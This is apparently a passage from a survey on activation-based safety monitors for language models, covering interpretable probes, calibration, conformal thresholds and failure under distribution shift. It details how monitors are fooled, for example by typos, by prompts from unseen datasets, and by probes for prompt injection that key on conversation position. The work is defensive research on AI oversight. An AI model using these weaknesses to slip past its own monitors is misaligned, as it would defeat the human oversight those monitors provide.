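A monitor called Geometry-Lite gives its inputs names. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, take the last token of a prompt and compute three margins at every layer. Each margin is a number that is positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the unsafe side:

1. The distance to the average unsafe activation minus the distance to the average safe one.
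2. The average distance to the eight nearest unsafe examples minus the average distance to the eight nearest safe ones.
3. The score of a linear probe for that layer.

For each kind of margin, 13 summaries describe how it changes across the network's layers. They include its final value, its lowest value, the share of layers where it is negative (on the unsafe side), and the first layer where it is negative. Logistic regression then combines all 39 summaries.

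Across nine language models and seven safety benchmarks, Geometry-Lite had an average AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.941 for the best single-layer linear probe. Feeding the linear probes' scores from all layers into another logistic regression gave 0.954. The named summaries therefore did not lower the AUROC, but nearly all the improvement came from using several layers.

Sim and Park used the summaries' names to find out which kind of evidence mattered. The 21 summaries of how far the margins lay on one side or the other reached 0.954 on their own. Summaries of movement towards the unsafe side reached 0.900, and those of the path's overall shape reached 0.851. Harmful prompts thus tend to stay on the unsafe side through many layers. This helps a researcher who wants to know where the signal is, but it is less useful to someone reviewing an alarm, because "the margin was negative in 24 layers"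 doesn't identify what was wrong with the prompt.

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, chose inputs that do describe the content. Their monitor detects 23 "cognitive elements", such as threatening someone, building trust, or telling the user to click on something, and applies written rules to them. The rule for tax scams is "threaten AND taxation". A recurrent network detects the elements as follows:

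1. For each element, a language model wrote several hundred short texts that express it.
2. The monitored model revises each text under an instruction to think about the element, while the researchers record its activations.
3. The recurrent network learns to recognise each element from these activations.
4. In use, an element counts as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation, and a rule fires when its elements are present in the required combination.

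An operator can change a rule without retraining anything, and each alarm comes with the words that triggered each element. On Mistral-7B, the average AUROC over nine kinds of misuse was 0.99, compared with 0.97 for a classifier trained directly on those kinds. The average false positive rate was close to zero on harmless conversations that GPT-4.1 wrote about related subjects, but 8.8% on ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection.

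A reviewer can catch some mistakes only if the rules are written down, and reading these rules reveals some likely problems. The rule against election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", which as written also covers a neutral guide to voting. The phishing rule has two versions that don't match. The readable version includes telling the user to "grant" something, while the formula uses the element for "provide/give" and leaves out the one for "grant/approve".

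GAVEL still uses a neural network to turn activations into elements, so a person can't tell from reading the rules whether it misclassifies a firm reminder about a deadline as a threat. Someone has to test each element separately, though this is a smaller and clearer job than testing "harmful" as a whole. Rozenfeld and colleagues describe the system as auditable, but their main experiments measure detection, not how well auditors find faults in it.

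### Trees on sparse autoencoder features

SAE features could supply meaningful inputs without anyone defining the concepts in advance. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary experiments at Anthropic on detecting prompts related to biological weapons. They trained logistic regression and decision trees five tests deep on both SAE features and raw activations. The trees did worse than logistic regression, but trees trained on SAE features did better than trees trained on raw activations, as one would expect if single features are more meaningful than single neurons.

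Bricken and colleagues also show a tree only two tests deep that is close to an ideal readable monitor. It uses three features, which respond to mentions of dangerous pathogens, questions about making something airborne, and questions about keeping a pathogen viable. All the thresholds are near zero, so each test in effect checks whether the subject came up. They suggest such a tree for cases where understanding the monitor matters more than its performance.

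The same experiments are the best evidence that readable inputs help people find mistakes. The logistic regression put a large weight on a feature that responds to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headings, and counted it as evidence that a prompt was harmless. Formatting has nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous, but prompts with such instructions were mostly harmless in the synthetic training data, so the classifier had learned a shortcut. A probe on raw activations can learn the same shortcut, but a person couldn't find it by looking at any single weight.

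Fixing the mistake was harder than finding it. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance didn't change on the prompts written by people but fell on most of the synthetic datasets. This was probably because several of the synthetic test sets had the same bias as the training data, so the shortcut had raised scores on them. An operator who judged the repair only by those scores would have put the shortcut back. Operators can find such a problem by reading the classifier, but they need test data without that bias to tell whether removing the feature helped.

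Some of the useful information also lies outside the features. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it performed about as well as one trained on the features. Adding the residual classifier's score to the features improved performance where the features had done worse than raw activations, but it gave the monitor one input that nobody could interpret.

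Rakuten's random forest uses SAE features to find personal data. Goodfire describes these features as "very interpretable", but doesn't report the results behind that description. Even if each test in the forest is meaningful, the forest as a whole is hard to read because it combines many trees.

### Can you trust the feature labels?

A person reading a decision tree over SAE features depends on the features being named accurately. Because there are thousands of features, researchers often have a language model name them. In *SAFER* (2025), for example, GPT-4o rates how relevant each feature is to safety, and only those with the highest rating count as safety features, so anyone reading these labels is relying on GPT-4o's judgement. *Mood Matters* (2026) adds that some features may have no clear meaning.

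A feature can get a good automatic interpretability score because it follows some regularity in the text, such as a particular word, even if the network has no corresponding concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, the usual scores were too similar to distinguish these SAEs from ones trained on real models.

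Features can also differ from one training run to the next. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) traces part of this to a few extremely large activation values that occur in many language models and can put up to 99.9% of the variance in activations along a single direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct that direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run learns a different one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

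The large values also make an SAE look more complete than it is. On Qwen2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Most of what distinguishes one text from another is probably outside that direction. To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. With this change, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

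A tree chooses features by how well they separate the training labels, not by how much removing them damages the model, so it may avoid the worst of these. But even with the correction, only 44% to 68% of all the features recurred. An auditor who retrains the SAE may get a different tree with differently named tests, and couldn't tell which tree explains the network.

### Does the monitor find the answer or work it out?

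Even a readable monitor with well-labelled inputs might reveal little about the network, because a flexible classifier may have learned to work out the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For a control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these invented labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

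| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but much better at memorising. Cutting it down to 10 hidden units made it more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, a training method that randomly ignores some inputs to discourage overfitting, didn't reliably help.

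In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) repeated the test on 25 models, including recent ones such as Llama 3.1 8B. Linear probes were again more selective than MLPs on average. For grammatical endings, such as plural or past tense, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6. For the base form of a word ("walk" for "walked"), it was close to zero, even in early layers where accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.

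That low figure doesn't show that the networks failed to represent the words. Both the control task and going from "walked" to "walk" involve looking up each word, so a probe that can identify words will do well on both. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that low selectivity means we can't tell what the probe has used. One method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on a control task but looked trustworthy on other tests. The paper makes a related objection to control tasks, that activations may contain the information needed to predict random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, which reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the final accuracy.

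None of this matters for detection alone, but it limits what an operator can conclude from an alarm. The operator can more safely say "this activation resembles those of deceptive answers" than "the model knew it was lying". Supporting the stronger statement requires changing the activation and checking whether the model's behaviour also changes, and even that can mislead. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the network needs the information, because the information may also be present elsewhere.

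Control tasks can still help a monitor's developer find shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from different points in a model's reasoning. Successes were more common at earlier points, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROCs were higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the real probes had learned more than the position.

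A safety monitor could recognise the source of a prompt in the same way. To test for this, its developer could shuffle the labels within each source dataset, train a second monitor on the shuffled labels, and compare the two. If no dataset contains both harmful and harmless prompts, shuffling changes nothing and the two monitors will perform equally well. The first stage of AlignTree uses separate datasets for harmful and harmless prompts, with Alpaca as the only harmless source, so the test could not rule out that its SVMs partly recognise the datasets.

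### What an auditor can check

The learners differ in which checks are practical, even if the developer has kept perfect records.

| Monitor | What explains one alarm | What an auditor can check directly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The exact contribution of every input | Whether raising an input can ever lower the score |
| Small tree | The path, without its unneeded conditions | Every rule, one at a time |
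| Forest or boosted trees | An approximate ranking of inputs, or a slow search | Individual trees, but not all their combinations |
| RBF SVM or nearest neighbours | Similar training examples | Whether those examples have the right labels |
| MLP or recurrent probe | Contributions that hold only for similar activations | Little beyond its results on test cases |

These checks are most useful when the specification contains a general rule. For example, a higher refusal score should never cancel an alarm if everything else stays the same. The auditor can check a linear probe on those scores just by looking at the sign of each weight, and a small tree by comparing its leaves. An ordinary forest may break the rule somewhere among its thousands of leaves, but the developer can prevent this by training it under a constraint, which common programs such as XGBoost support.

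To reproduce a decision, an auditor needs the monitor's weights and a record of the network's exact version, the layer and tokens the monitor read, any SAE and its training run, the alarm threshold, and the training set. The record should also include the activation itself, which takes up 16 kilobytes for one vector of 4,096 numbers. Rerunning the prompt may not be enough, because the same network can produce slightly different activations on different hardware or when it processes other users' requests at the same time. These differences can push a score near the alarm threshold across it. A tree is more exposed to this than a linear probe, because each of its tests has a threshold, and a tiny change in a value near any of them can send the input to a different leaf.

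An SVM's support vectors are training examples, so an auditor needs the original prompts to interpret them. Those prompts may contain private conversations or dangerous instructions. An auditor can explain an alarm from a linear probe or a tree without the prompts, but still needs access to the training set to check the labels.

A direct test of readability would be to give auditors trees, linear probes and forests with known faults, such as the formatting shortcut, and count how many faults they find in each type of monitor in a given time. The test should also count how often auditors flag sound rules as faulty, since a clear explanation can make a sound rule look suspicious or a bad one look reasonable.

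## Are the monitor's scores calibrated?

An auditor who can trace every step behind a score of 0.8 still may not know whether 80% of the cases with that score are harmful. A monitor can rank cases well and give wrong probabilities, or the reverse. Suppose three monitors score the same 200 requests, half of them harmful:

- Monitor A gives every harmful request 0.65 and every harmless one 0.55.
- Monitor B gives every request 0.5.
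- Monitor C gives 0.9 to 100 requests, of which 90 are harmful, and 0.1 to the other 100, of which 10 are harmful.

| Monitor | AUROC | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 |

Monitor A ranks the requests perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because every request it scores 0.65 is harmful and every request it scores 0.55 is harmless. Monitor B is perfectly calibrated but can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Monitor C makes mistakes, but an operator can read its scores as probabilities of harm.

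### Measuring calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, an evaluator sorts the cases into bins by score, usually ten, and plots the share of harmful cases in each bin against the bin's average score. For a calibrated monitor, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases n_b in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |harmful share in bin b − average score in bin b|

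The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both measures. The Brier score also rewards a monitor for telling cases apart, so monitor C beats monitor B.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With two bins instead of ten, all of monitor A's scores fall into the same bin, and its ECE drops from 0.45 to 0.10. The ECE also favours monitors whose scores barely vary between inputs. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers on a closely related measure, and a baseline that always predicts the average rate came first.

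When harmful requests are rare, expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score can make a monitor look better than it is. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that always outputs 0.001 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.001. For a safety monitor, the scores that matter are those near the alarm threshold, and they can be badly calibrated even when the overall ECE and Brier score are good.

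In practice, the monitor that ranks cases best may not be the best calibrated. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested monitors that predict when a language model will be misled by shortcuts in physics problems. Adding other features to the activations gave the highest AUROC but also the highest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.171. The monitor that used only activations had the best Brier score and, in one run, an ECE of 0.093.

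### How each learner distorts its scores

The classic comparison of classifier calibration is *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), which covers ten kinds of classifier trained on eight two-class problems. None of the problems involved activations, but many of the distortions it reports follow from how the learning algorithms work.

An SVM outputs a signed distance from its boundary, not a probability. The hinge loss is zero for every training example beyond the margin, so training does nothing to make larger distances correspond to greater certainty. When Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana rescaled the distances to run from 0 to 1, most fell in the middle. The reliability diagram was S-shaped because cases with fairly low scores were positive less often than their scores implied, and cases with fairly high scores were positive more often.

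Boosted trees had the same S-shape on seven of the eight problems. Newer boosting programs may not share it, because they usually minimise log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true class. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, the boosting program CatBoost had the second-best average rank on log-loss, and recalibrating it generally made it worse.

Averaging pulls a forest's scores away from 0 and 1. If a request is certainly harmless, the score is 0 only if every tree outputs 0, and any error can only raise it. For example, if five of 50 trees output 0.4 and the rest output 0, the score is 0.04. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found this effect on five of the eight problems, though it was weaker than for boosted trees.

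The pull towards the middle could be extreme on raw activations. In the earlier example of a forest with 4,096 one-test trees, each testing a different but equally informative neuron, the share of trees that vote "harmful" is nearly always between 47% and 53%. When the share is 51%, the actual chance of harm is 88%.

A single fully grown tree gives scores that are too extreme. Each leaf contains training examples of only one class, so the tree outputs only 0 or 1, often based on a few examples. In *Random Forest Calibration*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) work through a tiny dataset on which a tree with no splits has an expected Brier score of 0.25. One split lowers this to 0.19, but growing the tree fully raises it to 0.38. A common remedy, the Laplace correction, adds one imaginary example of each class to every leaf, so a leaf with three harmful examples and no harmless ones gives 0.8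 instead of 1. Another remedy, which Shaker and Hüllermeier trace to Zadrozny and Elkan, is to ignore leaves with too few examples.

Logistic regression starts with an advantage. At the weights that minimise its log-loss, the constant b satisfies

Σ (p_i − y_i) = 0

so the average score on the training data equals the share of harmful examples. This holds even with a penalty on the weights, provided the penalty leaves b alone. It guarantees only the average, however, and only on the training data. With more neurons than examples, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training data perfectly, and larger weights then always reduce the loss. Without a penalty, the training scores run to 0 and 1, and many scores on new data become far too confident. The reputation of logistic regression for good calibration therefore depends on a suitable penalty when the inputs are activations.

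Neural probes can be overconfident for the same reason. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that the small neural networks of 2005 were well calibrated, but Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that newer ones were not. Depth, width and the penalty on the weights all affected calibration. An MLP probe is as shallow as the older networks, but one with 410,000 weights trained on a few thousand examples can easily become overconfident.

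### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Both standard repairs learn a function that converts raw scores into probabilities. Platt scaling, which John Platt designed for SVMs, fits a sigmoid to the raw score f:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(A·f + B))

Platt scaling is logistic regression with the SVM score as its only input. It converts a score s into the probability 1/(1 + exp(As + B)) that an example is harmful. If the fit gives A = −2 and B = 0.5, a score of 1 becomes 0.82. To limit overfitting, Platt replaced the target of 1 for harmful examples with (N + 1)/(N + 2), where N is the number of harmful examples, and similarly raised the target for harmless examples slightly above 0.

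Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the labels by score and averages neighbours that are out of order. Suppose five cases, in order of increasing score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are out of order, so both become 0.5, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the ranking, but it overfits small samples and can output exactly 0 or 1.

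The calibration data must be separate from the monitor's training data, because the monitor scores its training data better than it would score new data. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling worked better with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 calibration examples, while isotonic regression was at least as good with 1,000 or more. After calibration, boosted trees, forests and SVMs gave the best probabilities of the ten methods they compared. A forest can avoid setting data aside by scoring each training example with only the trees that weren't trained on it.

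Later tests are less favourable to routine recalibration. Shaker and Hüllermeier compared versions of a random forest on 30 tabular datasets, with these averages:

| Forest | Brier score | Log-loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.086 | 0.34 | 0.081 |
| Tuned settings | 0.088 | 0.30 | 0.077 |
| Five times as many trees | 0.085 | 0.30 | 0.081 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.090 | 0.29 | 0.094 |
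| With isotonic regression | 0.096 | 1.02 | 0.080 |

Adding trees to the forest worked about as well as recalibrating it. Isotonic regression tripled the log-loss, probably because it gave some wrong scores of 0 or 1, which log-loss penalizes severely. The recalibrated forests also had less training data, since some of it was used for calibration.

Recalibration helps most when the scores start out badly wrong. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), Platt scaling cut a forest's ECE from 0.173 to 0.045, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.034. Across all of Manokhin and Grønhaug's classifiers and datasets, Platt scaling improved the log-loss only half the time. They recommend beta calibration, a more flexible curve that can leave good scores unchanged, and Venn–Abers prediction, which runs isotonic regression twice to produce a range of probabilities. Beta calibration improved the log-loss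 67% of the time, and Venn–Abers prediction improved it 63% of the time.

### Measurements on activations

The best evidence on activation probes comes from *Calibrating LLM Judges*, by Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues at Meta (2025). They studied language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. They trained a linear probe on the last token's activation to predict whether the model's verdict was right, using the Brier score as the training loss. The table shows the range of the probes' ECEs across six models, alongside the ECEs from asking each model how confident it was.

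| Test set | Linear probe | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, also used for training | 0.018–0.093 | 0.074–0.213 |
| JudgeBench | 0.048–0.135 | 0.107–0.263 |
| RewardBench | 0.067–0.190 | 0.007–0.078 |

The probe was well calibrated on new examples from the benchmark it was trained on but clearly underconfident on RewardBench, where the models' verdicts were right more often. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that conservative scores may suit safety uses. But underconfidence would also be expected if the probe's scores reflected the lower rate of correct verdicts in its training data. In that case, part of the error would be easy to correct.

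A limited search found no measurements of calibration for forests or SVMs on activations, and so no comparison with a linear probe on the same data. The tabular results can't replace such measurements, because activations differ too much from ordinary tables. AlignTree applies Platt scaling to its SVMs, but only to prepare inputs for a forest. The scaling preserves the order of each SVM's scores, and a tree uses only that order. The practical benefit is that scores from SVMs trained on different parts of the data end up on a common scale.

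### When harm is rare

A monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives probabilities for a world in which half of all requests are harmful. To correct them, convert the score p into odds, p/(1 − p), and multiply by the ratio of the odds of harm in use to the odds in training:

corrected odds = p/(1 − p) × [π_use/(1 − π_use)] / [π_train/(1 − π_train)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If the training data is balanced but only 1 request in 1,000 in actual use is harmful, the prior odds of harm fall from 1 in training to 1/999 in use. The corrected odds are therefore 9/999, a probability of about 0.9%.

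| Score from balanced training | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |

For a logistic regression probe, the correction only lowers the constant b (by 6.9 in the 1-in-1,000 case), so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC.

Small errors in scores near 1 matter a lot after correcting for the base rate. If averaging keeps a forest's scores below 0.95, its corrected probability stays below 1.9% when 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, however obvious the harm. A score of exactly 1 from isotonic calibration stays at 100% however rare harm is, because its odds are infinite. An operator should therefore calibrate the scores on data with a known mix of classes before adjusting for the base rate. Calibrating directly on ordinary traffic is rarely practical, since 1,000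 requests would contain about one harmful example.

Class weights have the same effect as a balanced training set. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained logistic regression probes on a set of prompts that was 47% malicious, and weighted the two classes equally. The probes' scores therefore reflect a 50% rate of malicious prompts, and an operator should correct from that figure. Class weights also distort the scores of tree ensembles. On a customer-churn dataset, *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found that isotonic regression corrected the scores best for four of the five models tested.

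The correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful requests changes between training and deployment, and that requests in each class still resemble the training examples for that class. The operator also has to know the base rate of harmful requests. This rate is hard to estimate when most harm goes undetected, and it can jump when an attack begins.

### Setting a threshold from harmless data

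An operator who only needs to limit false alarms can do without probabilities. Conformal methods set the threshold from the scores of harmless calibration cases. With n cases and a permitted false positive rate α, the threshold is the k-th highest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down, and only scores above it raise an alarm. For 999 cases and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A new harmless case is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it scores above the threshold at most 1% of the time. This works for any score, including an SVM's distance from the decision boundary or an anomaly detector's output.

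The guarantee requires the new request and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, which means any order of them would have been equally likely. A new kind of harmless request breaks this assumption. Gao set a threshold intended to keep false alarms on an AI agent's tasks below 10%, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate that high would have been less than 0.2%.

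The 1% is also an average over many calibration sets, and any one set may give a threshold that is too low. Gao uses a stricter rule that leaves at most a 5% chance of exceeding the permitted rate, provided the cases are independent. With 999 harmless cases and a limit of 1%, this rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth.

An operator can use the same reasoning to work out how much harmless data they need to support a claimed false positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no alarms in n independent harmless cases is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of no alarms in 3,000 cases is just under 5%, so 3,000 harmless cases without an alarm support a rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

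| False positive rate to rule out | Harmless cases needed with no alarms | With one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 90 |
| 1% | 299 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,000 |

Gao's test on web-browsing agents had 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, but even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate needs 29. Gao therefore set no threshold and did not report the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

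These numbers are counts of independent cases. Three thousand tokens from ten conversations provide little more evidence than ten cases, and variations on one prompt template may provide little more than a single case would. The bound also doesn't hold if a developer tries several monitors on the same harmless cases and keeps the one that raises no alarms.

### When a threshold is enough

A monitor that blocks, logs or refers inputs for review at a fixed rate uses only the order of its scores, so they don't need to be calibrated. Its performance near the threshold matters more than its overall AUROC. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained a refusal-predicting monitor to perform better at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold for a 10% false positive limit, it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to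 6.7%.

Calibrated probabilities let an operator weigh the cost of reviewing a request against the cost of missing a harmful one. Suppose a human review costs $2 and always stops the harm, while a missed harmful request costs $1,000. Review is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 2/1,000, or 0.2%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a calibrated monitor with balanced training data reaches that probability at a score of 0.67. If every missed request cost the same, the operator could find this threshold by trial and error. But missing a request for malware may cost far more than missing a rude message, and each cost needs its own threshold. Zadrozny and Elkan's *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* gives such varying costs as the main reason to want calibrated scores. The operator also needs calibrated scores to estimate how many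 harmful requests arrive each day by adding up the probabilities.

Calibration also matters when a developer combines monitors. If two calibrated monitors trained on balanced data both give 0.9, and their errors are independent within each class, their odds multiply to 81 to 1. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that is a 7.5% chance of harm, compared with 0.9% from one monitor alone. But if one monitor is a forest that gives 0.51 when the chance of harm is actually 88%, its score would barely change the combined odds. With enough labelled cases, the developer can instead fit a small logistic regression to the logarithms of both monitors' odds. This sets a weight for each monitor and can also account for errors they share.

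## What happens on data the monitor was not trained on

A monitor's AUROC and threshold are reliable only for data like the data used to measure them. Most monitors do worse on other data, often because of shortcut learning. A classifier learns to separate harmful examples from harmless ones, but it can use any difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to harm. If every harmful example is a question and every harmless one is an instruction, the classifier can get a perfect score by telling questions from instructions.

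Shortcuts are harder to notice than overfitting. The overfitted rules for CLIP's errors failed on other photographs from the same collection. A monitor that relies on a shortcut passes that test, because new examples from the same source contain the shortcut too. The anomaly detectors may have relied on a shortcut of this kind, the names in a prompt.

When an irrelevant feature predicts the label in the training data, the monitor's errors on new data depend on the learning algorithm. Suppose that dangerous content and a formatting quirk each separate the training examples perfectly. Logistic regression with the usual L2 penalty gives them equal weight, so a harmless prompt with the quirk scores about 0.5. A single decision tree tests only one of the two, because one test is enough to separate the training examples. If it tests for the quirk, it flags every harmless prompt that has the quirk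 and misses every dangerous prompt that lacks it. A random forest contains trees of both kinds, so it also scores a harmless prompt with the quirk near 0.5.

### Four ways for data to be new

New data can differ from the training data in topic, as when a monitor trained on banking conversations is applied to travel bookings, or in format, while the meaning stays the same. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested a change of format in *Latent Undertow* by adding ordinary typing errors to prompts. Their linear probe used Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the user's message, and caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. After an average of 3.3 small errors per message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop in place of a question mark, it caught 85.4% at the same false positive rate.

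The drop in performance came from reading the probe at a single token near the typos. A typo greatly changes the activation at its own position, but the effect falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the drop from 12 points to 0.9. Adding a short neutral text after the message and reading the probe at the end of that text reduced it to 0.6.

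Conversations can also be longer than those in the training data, which led one of the Gemini probes to miss 99.1% of attacks in long prompts. Finally, a monitor can face a kind of failure that was absent from its training data. When Fomin removed both collections of plainly harmful requests from a probe's training data, its accuracy on them was 44.6%, compared with 71.1% when only the collection being tested was removed. For jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, removing the whole category lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point more than removing a single collection.

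### Malicious prompts with the malice taken out

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied what classifiers on hidden states learn about malicious prompts. Their main classifier was an SVM, which they group with the linear methods. It used the last token's activation at the last layer and was at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the sources it had trained on.

The SVM missed most malicious prompts from sources it was not trained on. Wang and colleagues trained it on harmless instructions from Alpaca and malicious prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Across seven language models, it caught between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts in two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The malicious training prompts were largely questions, while AdvBench and HarmBench, like Alpaca, consist largely of instructions. The SVM may therefore have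 learned to tell questions from instructions.

In a second test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in malicious prompts but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The monitor should not flag these cleaned prompts. GPT-4o then paraphrased them to remove the phrasing of the malicious originals. The table gives the SVM's accuracy when the malicious prompts come from AdvBench.

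| Language model | Original prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

On Llama, the SVM flagged 79% of the harmless rewrites. Accuracy on cleaned prompts ranged from 8% to 37% across the sources tested. The SVM also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions, such as "How to kill a Python process".

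Two further results suggest that much of the original accuracy did not require understanding harm. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the same sources. An SVM was 94% to 98% accurate even on activations from the first layer.

Wang and colleagues point out that the language models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when asked directly. They conclude that the models understand harm but that probes fail to use that understanding. However, the researchers asked the models only about the original prompts, so it isn't clear that the models would have passed the test that the SVM failed.

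### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* measures the same problem on a larger scale, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributes to both training and test data. Fomin instead trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. For logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on the left-out datasets. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

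Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising which of these an example came from was enough to know its label. Classifiers trained to identify the source dataset were right 89% of the time using raw activations and 97% of the time using SAE features, compared with about 6% for guessing.

The best threshold varied from 0.01 on two of the held-out datasets to 0.73 on a third. The low threshold works on one of those two because 95% of its data is malicious, so flagging nearly everything gives a good F1 score. But the other is only 37% malicious, so its low threshold suggests that the scores had shifted. An operator who fixes the threshold in advance cannot know which case will apply to future traffic.

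Fomin tried seven standard remedies, most of which reweight the training examples or are meant to remove information about their source. The effect on accuracy ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points. The worst remedy was to delete the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21 points on one collection of email attacks but lowered it by 34 on a collection of tool-use attacks, probably because some of those directions also carry information about danger.

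### Position, length and matched negatives

Reweighting can't supply a comparison that is missing from the data. Kale and Vishwanath (October 2026) instead added the missing comparisons in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, a study of probes that detect instructions planted in the material an AI agent reads. They used six open models in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with applications for banking, office work, Slack and travel booking.

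In the usual set-up, a positive example is the moment after an agent has read planted text, and the negatives are other moments from the same attacked conversations. The two classes therefore also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. This model had no access to the activations or the words, but it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the activation probes.

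They then tested the probes on three kinds of harmless case at the same point in the conversation:

- A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the planted text.
- A look-alike has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice.
- A harmless instruction asks a human reader to do something ordinary, such as bring a laptop to a workshop.

The improved probe's training data also included the clean twins and look-alikes, the rest of the clean conversations, and some attacks stripped of their formatting, but not the harmless instructions. The figures are medians over the six models, first for applications seen in training and then for new ones.

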